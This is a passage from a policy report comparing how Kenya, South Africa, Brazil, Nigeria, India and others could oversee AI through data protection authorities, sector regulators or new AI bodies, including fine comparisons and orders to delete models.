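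The Bill also has no rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build their products. Latif calls this the Bill's most significant structural gap. A Kenyan bank that built a credit scorer on an American model would have to assess and document the system, but the American developer would have no obligations to the Kenyan regulator. Latif contrasts this with South Korea, whose AI law places duties on foreign operators with Korean users. South Korea did this without creating a separate regulator. Its science ministry leads, and the prime minister's office coordinates.

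### Who would handle the same complaint

The Bill gives Kenya's data protection office one of ten seats on an Advisory Committee, which the AI Commissioner would chair. The committee would meet at least four times a year and could only advise. No financial regulator has a seat, which Latif calls a design error because finance uses AI more than any other part of Kenya's economy.

Oraro warns of overlap with the data protection office and with cybercrime agencies, and wants the law to separate their roles clearly. It also points out that AI inspectors who examine training data could breach data protection law. Latif sees possible overlap with the regulators of communications, banking, insurance and capital markets, and with the national science commission. The Bill has no procedure for deciding which body acts first or for settling disagreements between them.

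If a mobile lender's software refuses a trader in Kisumu a loan, the trader could complain to the data protection office, since the refusal is an automated decision using personal data. The AI Commissioner could take the same complaint as a case of bias, and the Central Bank oversees digital lenders. Their orders might conflict. The data protection office could tell the lender to delete old application data, while clause 26 requires the lender to keep records of inputs for five years. The specific duty to keep records would probably prevail, but the lender might need a court ruling to be sure.

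Clause 14 offers a possible solution by letting the AI Commissioner delegate powers to any regulator created by an Act of Parliament. The Commissioner could hand complaints about credit scoring to the data protection office. But delegation would be voluntary, and a new office trying to establish itself has little incentive to give away its most visible cases.

CIPIT raises the simpler possibility of putting the AI office inside the data protection office from the start. This would resemble the AI unit at the European Data Protection Supervisor and would also require separate staff. It would settle the rivalry between the two offices, though the banking and communications regulators would remain outside the arrangement.

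### Why the Senate committee turned against it

The Bill had its first reading on 2 April 2026 and then went to the Senate's committee on information, communication and technology. Ngugi (2026) reported on 16 October that the committee had rejected it, in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*. Members thought the penalties too harsh and the compliance rules too heavy for a young industry, and feared that these would drive local developers out. Ngugi also describes an "AI Authority" and fines based on turnover, but neither appears in the Bill's clauses.

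By 4 December the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed, arguing that legislation should wait for a national AI policy, according to Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*. CIPIT had made a similar point, noting that work on the policy began in November 2025 and was unfinished when the Bill appeared. The full Senate does not appear to have voted. Mzalendo's online bill tracker page, *The Artificial Intelligence Bill*, lists the Bill at second reading with no recorded vote.

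The committee's first objection to a specialist AI regulator is essentially the one Barczentewicz makes about DPAs. Whether a regulator is too strict depends largely on the duties and penalties in its statute, and these can be as badly designed for a new body as for an old one. Meanwhile, the data protection office remains the Kenyan authority with the clearest power over automated decisions, and it has gained no staff or powers from the debate.

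### South Africa's argument for an institute first

South Africa is further from a decision. Its communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft National AI Policy in 2026, which left the country without a settled plan for who should regulate AI. Among existing bodies, the obvious candidate is the Information Regulator, which enforces the data protection law (POPIA) and the law on access to information.

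Sizwe Snail ka Mtuze, one of the Information Regulator's first members and now a professor of cyber law at Nelson Mandela University, told a conference in November 2026 that an independent AI institute, not the Information Regulator, should regulate AI. He said the two should work together on cases involving personal data (Mzekandaba, 2026, *InfoReg must not be AI regulator, says ex-member*). His view carries some weight because former officials more often want their old institution to grow.

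A new regulator can take years to begin enforcement, as the Information Regulator did. Parliament passed POPIA in 2013, the first members set up the office in December 2016, and companies had to comply from July 2021. An AI regulator that took the same eight years after its statute passed would not begin enforcement until the mid-2030s.

Asked about this delay, Snail ka Mtuze proposed that the president create the institute by proclamation and give it certain powers, so that it could start organising before the policy and legislation were ready. Until Parliament acted, though, the institute would probably have little power to inspect or fine private companies. It would also owe its existence to the president and, without a statute of its own, would be even easier to close than Niger's DPA, which the government abolished by decree in June 2026.

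The Information Regulator, by contrast, has already confronted the government. Snail ka Mtuze recalled that after hackers broke into the systems of the justice department, which funds the regulator, the regulator tried friendly meetings with the department and later moved on to enforcement notices. Snail ka Mtuze doubted that the public gained much when one part of the state fined another, but thought the notices made clear that the state had to obey the law too.

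## The case for sharing oversight among regulators

A government can leave AI to the regulators that already supervise each industry, rather than assign all of it to the DPA or a new AI authority. The central bank would check lenders' scoring models and the health regulator would check diagnostic software, using their existing inspectors and licensing powers. One body, often the DPA, would coordinate them and supervise AI wherever no other regulator does. The main advantage is expertise, since a bank examiner already understands lending. Sharing oversight is difficult mainly because one AI system can break several regulators' rules at once. Brazil has planned such an arrangement in detail, but its Congress has not yet made it law.

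### Brazil's national system

Early versions of Brazil's AI bill, Bill 2338/2023, relied on a central authority. Zanatta and Rielli (2024) recount in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* that the Senate had replaced this with a network of existing regulators by mid-2024. Businesses in several industries had pushed for the change because they did not want a new state agency with so much power. Brazil's DPA, the ANPD, also favoured the network and, in its May 2024 comments on the bill, called itself the most suitable body to lead the network (ANPD, 2024), much as Europe's DPAs had recommended themselves.

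The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), a law firm briefing, calls the vote unanimous. But Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs; texto segue para a Câmara* reports that the vote was symbolic, which leaves no record of individual votes, and names three senators who spoke against the bill.

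Gomes's *Complementação de Voto*, the version that the bill's rapporteur presented days before the vote, would create a National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA). Its members would include the ANPD, two advisory bodies and the sector regulators, such as the Central Bank, the telecommunications agency Anatel and the health agency Anvisa. They would divide the work as follows:

- The ANPD would coordinate the system. It would issue binding general rules on what organisations must publish about their AI, how they assess its impact and how they report serious incidents.
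- Sector regulators would write specific rules for AI in their own fields, carry out inspections and impose sanctions. They would also approve industry codes of conduct, which companies could draw up themselves.
- The ANPD would also be the "residual regulator", with full powers over AI in any economic activity that has no regulator of its own. An online clothes shop would probably come under the ANPD for this reason.

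Some senators tried to delete the residual role because they thought it concentrated too much power. They also pointed out that the text granted it twice. Gomes replied that the role filled a gap without overlapping with anyone else's powers, and he kept both articles.

The boundary is less clear than that reply suggests. A bank and a supermarket might buy the same software for screening job applicants. Because the bill assigns oversight of AI by economic activity, the Central Bank would arguably supervise the bank's copy and the ANPD would supervise the supermarket's, although central banks don't specialise in hiring. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota técnica Sistema nacional de governança e regulação de IA* (2025) asks whether "residual regulator" is a legal concept, and how the role fits with setting standards for sector regulators. The ANPD would be the Central Bank's equal when the two divided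 up cases, but it would also write general rules that the Central Bank had to follow.

### The government's companion bill

In December 2025 the government sent Congress a second bill, PL 6237/2025, which covers many of the same issues as the first, Bill 2338. According to Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, CGI.br (2026), the second bill was meant to avoid a constitutional defect in the first. Brazil's president must initiate laws that give new duties to federal executive bodies, but a senator introduced Bill 2338.

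The second bill would also change who is in charge by putting a Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence at the top of the system (text reproduced in Marques Junior, 2025, *Indicação nº 121/2025*). The heads of up to five ministries would sit on it with the head of the ANPD. The Council would approve strategic guidelines for the ANPD and the sector regulators to carry out. It would have to consult them first, but could ignore their advice.

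| | Senate bill, shortly before the vote | Government's companion bill |
|---|---|---|
| Body at the top | ANPD | Council of ministers and the head of the ANPD |
| Binding general rules | ANPD | ANPD, which must also carry out the Council's guidelines |
| Main AI supervisor for banks | Central Bank | Central Bank |
| Express power to audit a bank's AI | ANPD | Central Bank |
| Joint investigations | High-risk systems only | Any AI system, on well-founded suspicion |

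The Council could settle general disputes about who does what, which the Senate's bill leaves to negotiation. But it would weaken the ANPD's independence, since a minister whose department runs a welfare-fraud detector would help set the strategy for regulating it. A provision in the companion bill would let the ANPD ask public bodies about the training data behind their high-risk systems, but respond only with recommendations and technical notes.

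### Why the Chamber has not voted

The Senate's bill went to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, where Aguinaldo Ribeiro became rapporteur. He and the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, scheduled the report for 19 May 2026 and the vote for 27 May, but missed both dates. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that on 9 June Motta ruled out a vote that week because the report was unfinished, other business was blocking the agenda and talks with the Senate were continuing. By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

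On 21 August, TozziniFreire attributed the delay to political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the election calendar, and added that the companion bill had complicated matters. The bill also deals with copyright and workers' rights, which both caused long fights in the Senate. The delay is therefore weak evidence that shared oversight itself is unpopular.

On 1 October the bill was still in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). It was still there on 5 November (Caldero, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, 2026), and the Chamber does not appear to have voted since. In June the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a separate, narrower consumer bill that includes human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination (TeleSíntese, *Comissão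 aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA*, 2026).

### What Brazilian regulators did without the law

The ANPD did not wait for Congress. It set up an AI sandbox, a scheme in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision, and chose three companies, as TozziniFreire describes:

- Metatext is testing Guardion.AI, a security platform for autonomous AI agents. It uses synthetic data to reduce the risks.
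- Synapse AI is testing a system for managing railways in real time. It replaces identifying details with codes and works in secure environments.
- Prevvine Tecnologia is testing STAIDOC, a medical tool built on customised language models. Medical professionals take part in the assessments.

The first cycle began on 18 March 2026 and mostly involved setting up the test environments and listing technical, legal and operational problems. The ANPD reported on 2 July that the companies needed better communication with the University of São Paulo's AI centre and that governance practices were emerging. Later cycles were to examine security, transparency and data governance before the sandbox closed in December.

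These findings are modest, as one would expect from a first cycle. The ANPD is learning how such systems work, which a coordinator needs to know. But because all three companies volunteered, the sandbox cannot show whether the ANPD could make an unwilling company change its product.

Other regulators also issued rules. The Federal Council of Medicine, which regulates doctors, adopted a resolution in February 2026 that took effect on 26 August. It treats AI as a support tool and leaves the final decision on diagnosis and treatment to the doctor. It also bars AI systems from communicating a diagnosis directly to a patient and requires medical institutions that develop or contract for AI to have internal processes to govern it.

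Anatel's general telecommunications regulation of April 2025 contains eight binding principles for AI, including reliability, non-discrimination and explainability. They apply whether an operator uses AI to detect fraud or to answer customers' calls. The securities commission, CVM, has so far done less to regulate companies. Its July 2026 resolution created an internal technology division, whose tasks include writing guidelines for using advanced analytical tools.

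The medical resolution is the best argument here for using sector regulators. A DPA could require a hospital to protect a scan and explain an automated decision, but it would have little basis for deciding whether to allow software to diagnose cancer. Anatel's principles are much more general, and a DPA could have written most of them.

Without a law, though, nobody has to make these rules fit together, and some industries have no regulator to write any. In those industries, Brazilians can take complaints about AI to the consumer authorities, public prosecutors or the courts, which CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Brazil* lists among the country's existing overseers. They can also go to the ANPD if personal data are involved.

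### Cenfri's proposal for Africa

In Africa, the argument for sharing has more to do with overloaded DPAs. *Reassessing the role of data protection authorities in Africa* (2026), from Cenfri, a South African research organisation that works on financial inclusion, begins with the GDPR model, in which one law covers every industry and one authority enforces it. This gives everyone the same duties and leaves fewer gaps. But the rules can be vague when applied to a particular industry, and the model only works if the country has a functioning authority. Cenfri notes that Lesotho passed its law in 2011 and has still not appointed its commission, while South Africa's much better-resourced regulator reports severe capacity problems.

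Cenfri proposes giving sector regulators a larger role in oversight, especially financial regulators, which often had rules on customer data before their countries had a data protection law. They could write and enforce detailed rules under the DPA's oversight, or interpret the national law more independently. A more cautious government could have them help the DPA write guidance. The general data protection law would remain in every case, since the African Continental Free Trade Area's digital trade protocol requires countries to have one.

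The main African precedent is South Africa's codes of conduct. The country's data protection law lets an industry body apply for a code that sets out how the law's general duties apply to its industry. The Information Regulator has issued codes that the Banking Association and the Credit Bureau Association drafted for their industries.

Industry drafted these codes and the Information Regulator had to approve them. They therefore show that a DPA can use an industry's knowledge without giving up its authority, but not that a financial regulator can take over some of a DPA's work. Cenfri describes the codes as "bottom-up" shaping of policy by industry. Its British example is closer to the proposal. The Financial Conduct Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office sign memoranda that divide their responsibilities, and they also share information and run joint projects, including AI sandboxes.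 However, that arrangement needs a functioning DPA, which Lesotho does not have.

Cenfri also expects financial regulators to strike a better balance between innovation and protection. They may well be more open to new products. But a central bank's main concern is usually keeping banks solvent, and a lending model can treat applicants unfairly without putting the bank at risk. An African government that made its central bank responsible for overseeing AI in lending would need to add fair treatment of borrowers to the central bank's duties.

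### Fifteen authorities in Ireland

Ireland has spread the work more widely by naming 15 authorities to enforce the EU's AI Act, according to *EU AI Act enforcement gears up with 15 authorities named in Ireland*, a report by the civil society project CADE. The authorities include the Central Bank, the Data Protection Commission, the media regulator, the competition and consumer regulator, and the Health and Safety Authority. A new National AI Office was to coordinate them and deal with EU institutions.

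The DPA leads in the Senate's version of the Brazilian system, while Ireland's is one member among many. The Irish design spares the Data Protection Commission from coordinating 14 other bodies, but it requires another office and many capable regulators, which a small African state may lack.

### A bank's AI loan officer

Suppose a Brazilian bank uses an AI system to interview loan applicants and decide whether to lend to them. The system starts showing some applicants other people's income details. It also turns down women more often than men with similar finances.

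Under present law, any of several bodies could act first, without waiting for the others. The ANPD could investigate the leak and the automated refusals under the data protection law, and the Central Bank supervises the bank. Consumer authorities and public prosecutors could also open cases.

Under the Senate's bill as Gomes presented it, the bank would have to report a serious incident to the Central Bank, which could order the bank to reverse or limit the damage. The reporting duty would begin only once the Central Bank had set a deadline and defined "serious". The data protection law would still require the bank to tell the ANPD about a serious leak, so both regulators would probably hear of the leak at about the same time.

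The discrimination might go unreported for much longer. A woman who is refused a loan does not know how the system treated similar men, and the bank may not have checked. The Central Bank is probably better able to find the pattern, because it can ask for thousands of loan files while the ANPD receives complaints one at a time.

The next steps depend partly on whether the system is high-risk. The bill's list of high-risk uses, as Zanatta and Rielli describe it, does not mention credit by name. It covers AI that determines access to essential services, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether a personal loan is one. If the system is high-risk, the bill lets the applicant demand an explanation and human review, and lets the two regulators investigate jointly. If it is not, she still has the bill's right to non-discrimination, and the regulators could later add credit to the list. The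 companion bill would allow a joint investigation in either case.

Both regulators could probably stop the system. The bill's sanctions include suspending an AI system and fines of up to 50 million reais per infringement, and sector regulators can impose sanctions in their own fields. Sanctions come only after a procedure in which the bank can defend itself. In emergencies, the bill lets the "competent authority", which is the ANPD, take preventive measures before that procedure ends. The ANPD has intervened quickly before, when it ordered Meta in 2024 to suspend AI training on Brazilians' posts. The Central Bank would have to rely on its incident orders or on banking law.

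The ANPD and the Central Bank might well disagree. The ANPD could want the loan officer offline that day, while the Central Bank could prefer to keep it running with staff checking every decision, so that customers can still borrow. The bill encourages the two to sign an agreement on such cases in advance, but if they had not, its articles on the SIA name nobody to settle the dispute. The companion bill's Council could issue guidelines on coordination, but it has no procedure for deciding a live case, and a group of ministers would be poorly suited to deciding whether one bank's software stays on. The bank would have to follow the stricter order or go to court.

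An agreement could avoid most of this by letting either regulator suspend a system but requiring both to approve its return to use. Applicants would be safer, though a bank could lose weeks of business while the regulators argued. Lesotho has no commission to sign such an agreement, so its central bank would have to deal with both the leak and the lending.

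## What powers do data protection laws give over AI?

A DPA keeps its powers under data protection law however its country divides AI oversight. These laws have similar principles and definitions, but they differ much more in the enforcement powers they give the authority. Some set fines too small to matter to a large AI developer.

Six laws show the range of powers that data protection laws give over AI. Nigeria's is the *Nigeria Data Protection Act, 2023* (Official Gazette, 2023). The country's DPA, the Nigeria Data Protection Commission, added detailed rules in its *General Application and Implementation Directive (GAID) 2025* (2025). According to Anigbogu's *From principles to practice*, the directive took effect on 19 September 2025 and replaced a 2019 regulation. Kenya's law is the *Data Protection Act* (Kenya Law, 2019). The other four are South Africa's Protection of Personal Information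 Act (POPIA), Senegal's 2008 law on personal data, Brazil's General Data Protection Law and India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023.

### The six laws side by side

The first column of the table gives each power and, in brackets, the overseer's task that it serves.

| Power | Nigeria | Kenya | South Africa | Senegal | Brazil | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration (learn that a system exists) | Organisations "of major importance" | Organisations above set thresholds | Information officers; prior authorisation for some uses | Declaration or authorisation of most uses | None | None for ordinary controllers |
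| Impact assessment (judge its risk) | Before high-risk processing | Before high-risk processing, with the report due 60 days ahead | In regulations, not the Act | None; some uses need authorisation instead | When the DPA asks for one | Only for "significant" companies |
| Entry and inspection (inspect it) | Data and documents on demand; search by warrant | Audits; data and documents on demand; search by warrant | Information on notice; search by warrant | Site visits, with a judge's approval if the occupant objects | Audits | Summons and inspection of data, without disrupting business |
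| Order to stop (stop it or change it) | Cease-and-desist order | Enforcement notice giving at least 21 days | Enforcement notice | Interruption for up to three months, or a ban | Suspension for up to six months, renewable, or a ban | Binding directions; the government can block repeat offenders |
| Maximum fine (make a penalty stick) | The greater of ₦10 million and 2% of yearly gross revenue | The lower of KSh5 million and 1% of yearly turnover | R10 million | 100 million CFA francs | 2% of revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million per infringement | ₹2.5 billion |
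| Reach over foreign companies (all five) | If they process data of people in Nigeria | If they process data of people in Kenya | If they use equipment or other means in the country | If they use means of processing in the country | If they serve people in Brazil or process their data | If they offer people in India goods or services |
| Exemption for state security (limits all five) | Partial | Broad, but some principles still apply | Only where other legislation has adequate safeguards | Covered, with special rules | Outside the law | Complete for agencies the government names |

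India's DPA cannot yet use most of its powers. Under the timetable the government published in November 2025, the main duties and penalties begin in May 2027.

### Which parts of an AI system the laws cover

Data protection law applies to any AI system that uses information about an identifiable person. In a Kenyan lender's credit-scoring system, that information includes the repayment histories in the training data, the phone records an applicant submits, and the score itself. The *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner issued in July, treats risk scores, behavioural profiles and predictions as personal data even though the borrower never supplied them. A borrower can therefore ask to see the score and have it corrected if it is based on wrong information.

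The laws differ most over text and images that developers copy from the web. Kenya's Act lets a company collect personal data indirectly if people have deliberately made them public, but the company still needs a lawful basis for using them, and the guidance note confirms that public availability is not one. India's Act does not apply to personal data that people have published themselves. South Africa's and Senegal's laws apply to a foreign company only if it uses equipment or other means of processing inside the country. An American developer that scrapes South African websites from servers in Virginia could argue that South Africa's law does not apply to it.

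All six laws apply only to personal data. In the Kenyan guidance note's list of common AI uses, credit scoring, recruitment and facial recognition need an impact assessment, but software that predicts when industrial machines will need maintenance does not, provided it uses no personal data. That is legally correct, but a maintenance model that misses a fault in a power station could leave a city without electricity. South Africa's law goes slightly further than the others because it also protects companies, such as a supplier that a model wrongly marks as a fraud risk.

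These laws also mostly don't cover a model's capabilities. A developer could describe its training data accurately, assess every privacy risk and register on time without telling the DPA whether its model can write working malware. The DPA could investigate if someone used that malware to steal customer records, but its case would probably be against the company that lost the records.

### Finding, inspecting and stopping a system

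A Kenyan organisation that registers must describe its data, its purposes, the people concerned and its safeguards, but it does not have to mention any AI model. Senegal's older system is more useful for overseeing some AI because a company needs the data protection authority's authorisation before it processes biometric data, so the authority should learn about a facial recognition system before the company uses it.

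Impact assessments are more informative. Kenyan organisations must submit theirs to the Data Commissioner, who heads the DPA, 60 days before high-risk processing begins. The Act does not specify how this applies to a model that is retrained every month. If each retraining counted as new processing, a lender would always have a version awaiting permission. If retraining never counted, the submitted assessment would soon be out of date. Nigeria requires organisations to consult the Commission before processing only if the assessment shows that the risk would remain high despite the planned safeguards.

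Both countries' DPAs can demand documents and electronic data, but they need a court warrant to search premises. The Nigerian warrant is unusually well suited to software because, according to the Official Gazette, it lets officers search and decrypt data on any computer system and require someone who knows the system to produce the data. A law enforcement officer must accompany them.

Neither Act mentions testing a model. Kenya's lets the Commissioner audit an organisation's systems and require "explanations, information and assistance". The Commissioner could probably use these powers to make a lender run its scoring model on a thousand invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. An inspector would learn much less from reading the model's parameters. Brazil's law is more specific and lets the data protection authority audit a system for discrimination if a company cites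 trade secrets to avoid explaining an automated decision.

Nigeria's regulator can also stop an AI system faster than Kenya's. Nigeria's Commission may issue a cease-and-desist order when a company is merely "likely to violate" the Act. The order must set a deadline, but the Act sets no minimum period. A Kenyan enforcement notice must give the company at least 21 days, during which an unfair credit-scoring system could reject thousands more loan applicants.

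The Kenyan Commissioner can also suspend transfers of personal data abroad, which would stop a lender from sending applications to a model on a foreign server. The Commissioner can also cancel an organisation's registration after asking it to explain itself. An organisation above the registration threshold cannot lawfully use personal data without being registered, so cancellation would stop its AI and much of its other business.

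### What the largest fine would cost a developer

Suppose an American AI developer has worldwide revenue of $20 billion a year, including $600 million in Brazil and $50 million in Nigeria. The next table shows the largest single fine it could face under each law, alongside the GDPR's maximum of 4 per cent. The conversions assume 130 Kenyan shillings, 560 CFA francs, 17 rand, 5.5 reais and 90 rupees to the dollar.

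| Law | Largest single fine | Share of yearly revenue | Time to earn it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | $38,000 | 0.0002% | 1 minute |
| Senegal | $180,000 | 0.0009% | 5 minutes |
| South Africa | $590,000 | 0.003% | 15 minutes |
| Brazil | $9.1 million | 0.05% | 4 hours |
| India | $28 million | 0.14% | 12 hours |
| Nigeria, on worldwide revenue | $400 million | 2% | 7 days |
| GDPR | $800 million | 4% | 15 days |

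Kenya's figure is so low because section 63 caps fines at five million shillings or 1 per cent of turnover, "whichever is lower". One per cent of this developer's turnover would be $200 million, so the five million shilling ceiling applies. A Nairobi start-up with a turnover of 20 million shillings could be fined the full 1 per cent, a share of turnover about 5,000 times the multinational's.

Fines can add up because Kenya Law's *The Data Protection (Complaints Handling Procedure and Enforcement) Regulations* (2022) require a separate penalty notice for each breach and allow a daily fine of up to 10,000 shillings until the company fixes the breach. Ten breaches would still cost the developer only about $385,000, plus daily fines of less than $80 for each breach. A company might also argue that the regulations cannot raise a penalty above the Act's ceiling.

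Nigeria's 2 per cent is less certain than it appears in the table, because the Act refers to the company's "annual gross revenue" without specifying where it was earned. The Commission could claim 2 per cent of worldwide revenue, while the developer would presumably argue that only its Nigerian revenue counts, which would reduce the fine from $400 million to $1 million. Brazil's drafters avoided this ambiguity by specifying revenue in Brazil.

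India's maximum penalty applies to failures of data security. A developer that trained AI on personal data is more likely to be accused of using the data without a lawful ground, for which the penalty is capped at 500 million rupees, or about $5.6 million.

Besides fining a company, Nigeria's Commission can order it to compensate victims or to account for the profits it made from a violation. If a company earns a lot from a model in Nigeria, those profits could exceed the fine, although someone would have to work out how much of them came from the unlawful data. Kenya's Act gives victims a right to uncapped compensation. Anyone who ignores an enforcement notice there risks up to two years in prison, which would matter more to a local manager than to a company in California.

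Kenya's regulations provide for a penalty notice when a company fails to comply with an enforcement notice, so a fine usually comes late in the process, and a company that corrects its behaviour in time may pay nothing. By January 2026 the DPA had issued 134 enforcement notices and 20 penalty notices, according to allAfrica's *Kenya*. Its decisions bind the parties and have the force of a court order. It can act to recover a fine once the payment deadline in the penalty notice has passed, any appeal is over or the time to appeal has run out.

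### Exemptions for police and security agencies

If a city's police force installs facial recognition cameras, the DPA's powers depend largely on the exemption for state security.

In Nigeria the police would not have to carry out an impact assessment. When public authorities process data to deal with crime or national security, the Act exempts them from most obligations in its Part V, including that one. They must still follow the basic principles, have a lawful basis and report breaches. The Nigeria Data Protection Commission states in its directive that people also keep their rights, which is consistent with the Act because those rights are in Part VI. A person the cameras wrongly identified could still complain, though the Commission might have no assessment to examine.

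Kenya's exemption is looser. Section 51 exempts processing that is "necessary for national security or public interest", and the Act does not define public interest. A welfare ministry could try to claim the exemption for software that decides who receives benefits. Exempt processing must still follow the principles on lawful processing, minimal collection, data quality and security, but it does not require an impact assessment. Under the guidance note, police use of AI should have both an assessment and independent oversight, but a force could reply that the Act exempts it from both.

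South Africa's exemption protects people better. POPIA excludes work on national security and crime only to the extent that other legislation contains adequate safeguards, so a police force without such legislation remains under the Information Regulator. India's protects them least, because the central government can exempt a whole agency by naming it in a notification. The wording of these exemptions probably matters more than the size of any fine when the state uses AI on its own citizens.

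### What Nigeria's directive requires

Articles 43 and 44 of Nigeria's directive are closer to AI regulation than anything in the Act. They cover organisations that use "emerging technologies", including AI, to process personal data. Such an organisation has to:

- write down technical and organisational limits for the system, covering matters such as automated decisions, children and sensitive data;
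- carry out an impact assessment that looks for "disparate outcomes", meaning adverse effects of otherwise proper processing;
- consider testing the system in a low-risk setting before wider use;
- rework and retest it until the results are satisfactory, or discard it if the privacy risk cannot be reduced;
- monitor it wherever it is in use.

The organisation files its limits and its assessment with its yearly compliance audit. This helps the Commission learn which AI systems exist and gives its plan to check AI through audits some basis in written rules. But organisations in the lowest of the three classes of "major importance" renew their registration each year instead of filing an audit, so a small lender in that class could use AI without the Commission learning of it.

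The directive also tells organisations to assess how processing affects fundamental rights other than privacy, and it lists discrimination as a breach of data ethics. It extends the registration system to foreign companies by treating a company that targets people in Nigeria as "operating in Nigeria" even if it has no office there.

Parts of the directive could fail in court. The Act allows the Commission to issue directives, but the Act prevails where they conflict. For instance, the directive requires consent for fully automated decisions with serious effects, while the Act also permits such decisions when a contract makes them necessary, so a lender could probably rely on the Act. The penalties apply to violations of the Act and of "subsidiary legislation" made under it, and a company might argue that a directive is neither. The Commission would have a reasonable answer for impact assessments,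 because section 28 expressly lets it issue directives about them.

### What Kenya's guidance note asks, and whether it binds

Kenya's guidance note is more detailed than Nigeria's two articles and covers an AI system from design to retirement. Most of its instructions are for developers, who build or train a system, and deployers, who use one in their operations. In the note, "user" means only a person who operates the system for a deployer.

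Developers must find a lawful basis for the personal data they train on and record where the data came from. They should test for bias during development, document the model's design and test results, and delete or anonymise the training data after training unless they have a separate reason to keep it. In one of the note's examples, a public hospital may not give patient records to a company building a commercial diagnostic tool without further legal authority, because it collected the records to treat patients.

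Deployers have to tell people that they use AI, explain what it does with their data and offer human review of serious decisions. They need written contracts with AI suppliers that process data for them, and a lawful way to send the data abroad. Under the note, they should also watch for falling accuracy, keep a register of AI incidents and arrange periodic audits of the algorithm.

For generative AI, the note asks companies to reduce the risk that a model repeats personal data from its training or invents facts about real people. It defines a "foundation model provider" but gives these providers few duties of their own. The specific measures for generative AI use "should", while most of the note uses "shall".

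That choice of verb has less legal effect than it seems to, because the note is not itself binding law. Section 74 of the Act, in the text published by Kenya Law, lets the Commissioner issue guidelines, but only the Cabinet Secretary can make regulations. An enforcement notice must specify a provision of the Act that the company has broken or is likely to break. The Commissioner therefore could not punish a bank merely for having no AI governance committee, which the note requires but the Act does not mention. If the bank had skipped an impact assessment for its credit scorer, the Commissioner could act under section 31 and use the note as evidence that credit scoring is high-risk. The High Court would decide on appeal whether that reading was right.

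The note is also inconsistent in places. It calls a data protection officer mandatory for health AI in one table and "strongly advisable" elsewhere, while the Act says only that organisations "may" appoint one. Its checklist tells companies to keep their impact assessments ready for inspection, but the Act requires them to submit them 60 days in advance, so a company that followed only the checklist could break the law. Even so, the note will probably change what careful companies do, because it shows how the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner intends to read the Act.

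### Ordering a company to delete or retrain a model

Suppose the hospital hands over the records anyway and the company trains its diagnostic model on them. Kenya's Commissioner could order the company to erase the records, because section 40 covers unlawfully obtained data. But the company would still have the model, which may be the only reason it wanted the records.

None of the six laws expressly gives the DPA power to order a model's deletion, so such an order would have to rest on a more general provision. Whether one would support it depends partly on whether the model contains personal data. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and sometimes an attacker can recover parts of the training data from them. If someone can extract a patient's record, the company arguably still holds that record, and section 40 would support an order to remove it. If the only way to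 remove it were to retrain the model without it, the order would in effect require retraining.

If nobody can extract the records from the model, the Commissioner would have to rely on section 58, which allows an enforcement notice to require steps that "remedy or eliminate the situation" behind a likely contravention. The Commissioner could argue that deleting the records remedies little while the company keeps the model it trained on them. The company could reply that the weights are not personal data, that using them breaks no provision, and that destroying a useful medical tool would be disproportionate. The wording of section 58 can support either side. The Commissioner's case would be strongest if all the training data were unlawful, and weakest if a few hundred unlawful records were mixed into millions of lawful ones.

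The guidance note helps the company somewhat. It tells organisations to deal with personal information in model weights, but accepts that removing it may not be technically feasible. If it isn't, they must document why and take other measures, such as blocking certain outputs. The company's lawyers would certainly quote this passage, although it concerns individual requests for erasure rather than the unlawful training of a whole model.

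Nigeria's Commission has somewhat better powers. Section 47 lets it order a company to stop processing and to take specific measures that "avoid, remedy, or eliminate" the situation that caused the violation. Unlike the Kenyan provision, this wording covers the cause of a past violation, in this example the unlawful training. The duty to rework, retest or discard an AI tool gives the Commission a written standard to enforce, although "discard" may only require the organisation to stop using the tool. If a court refused to let the Commission order deletion, the Commission could still pursue the profits.

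Regulators elsewhere have gone further. In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete models built from its users' face data. The European Data Protection Board accepted in its December 2024 opinion on AI models that a national DPA could order a model erased if that was proportionate. Neither precedent binds a Kenyan or Nigerian court, but the Board's reasoning could have some influence because the African provisions resemble the European ones.

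An order's effect also depends on who receives it. A Lagos lender that rents access to an American model can stop using it, switch to another or change the instructions it sends, but it cannot retrain or delete the model. The Commission would have to order the developer to do that.

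## What the GDPR taught about automated decisions

Data protection law also gives individuals a right against decisions that software makes about them. Article 22 of the GDPR is the model for this right, and most African data protection laws contain some version of it. European courts have tested Article 22 mainly in disputes over credit scores, which estimate how likely someone is to repay a loan. Their rulings show how the right can help a person who has been turned down by an automated decision, and how long that can take.

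### How Article 22 works

Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's highest court is the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, sets out three conditions, all of which must hold:

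- There has to be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but recital 71, a paragraph in its preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.
- The decision has to rest solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate things like someone's finances, health or performance at work.
- The decision has to have legal effects, such as ending a contract, or affect the person to a similar degree.

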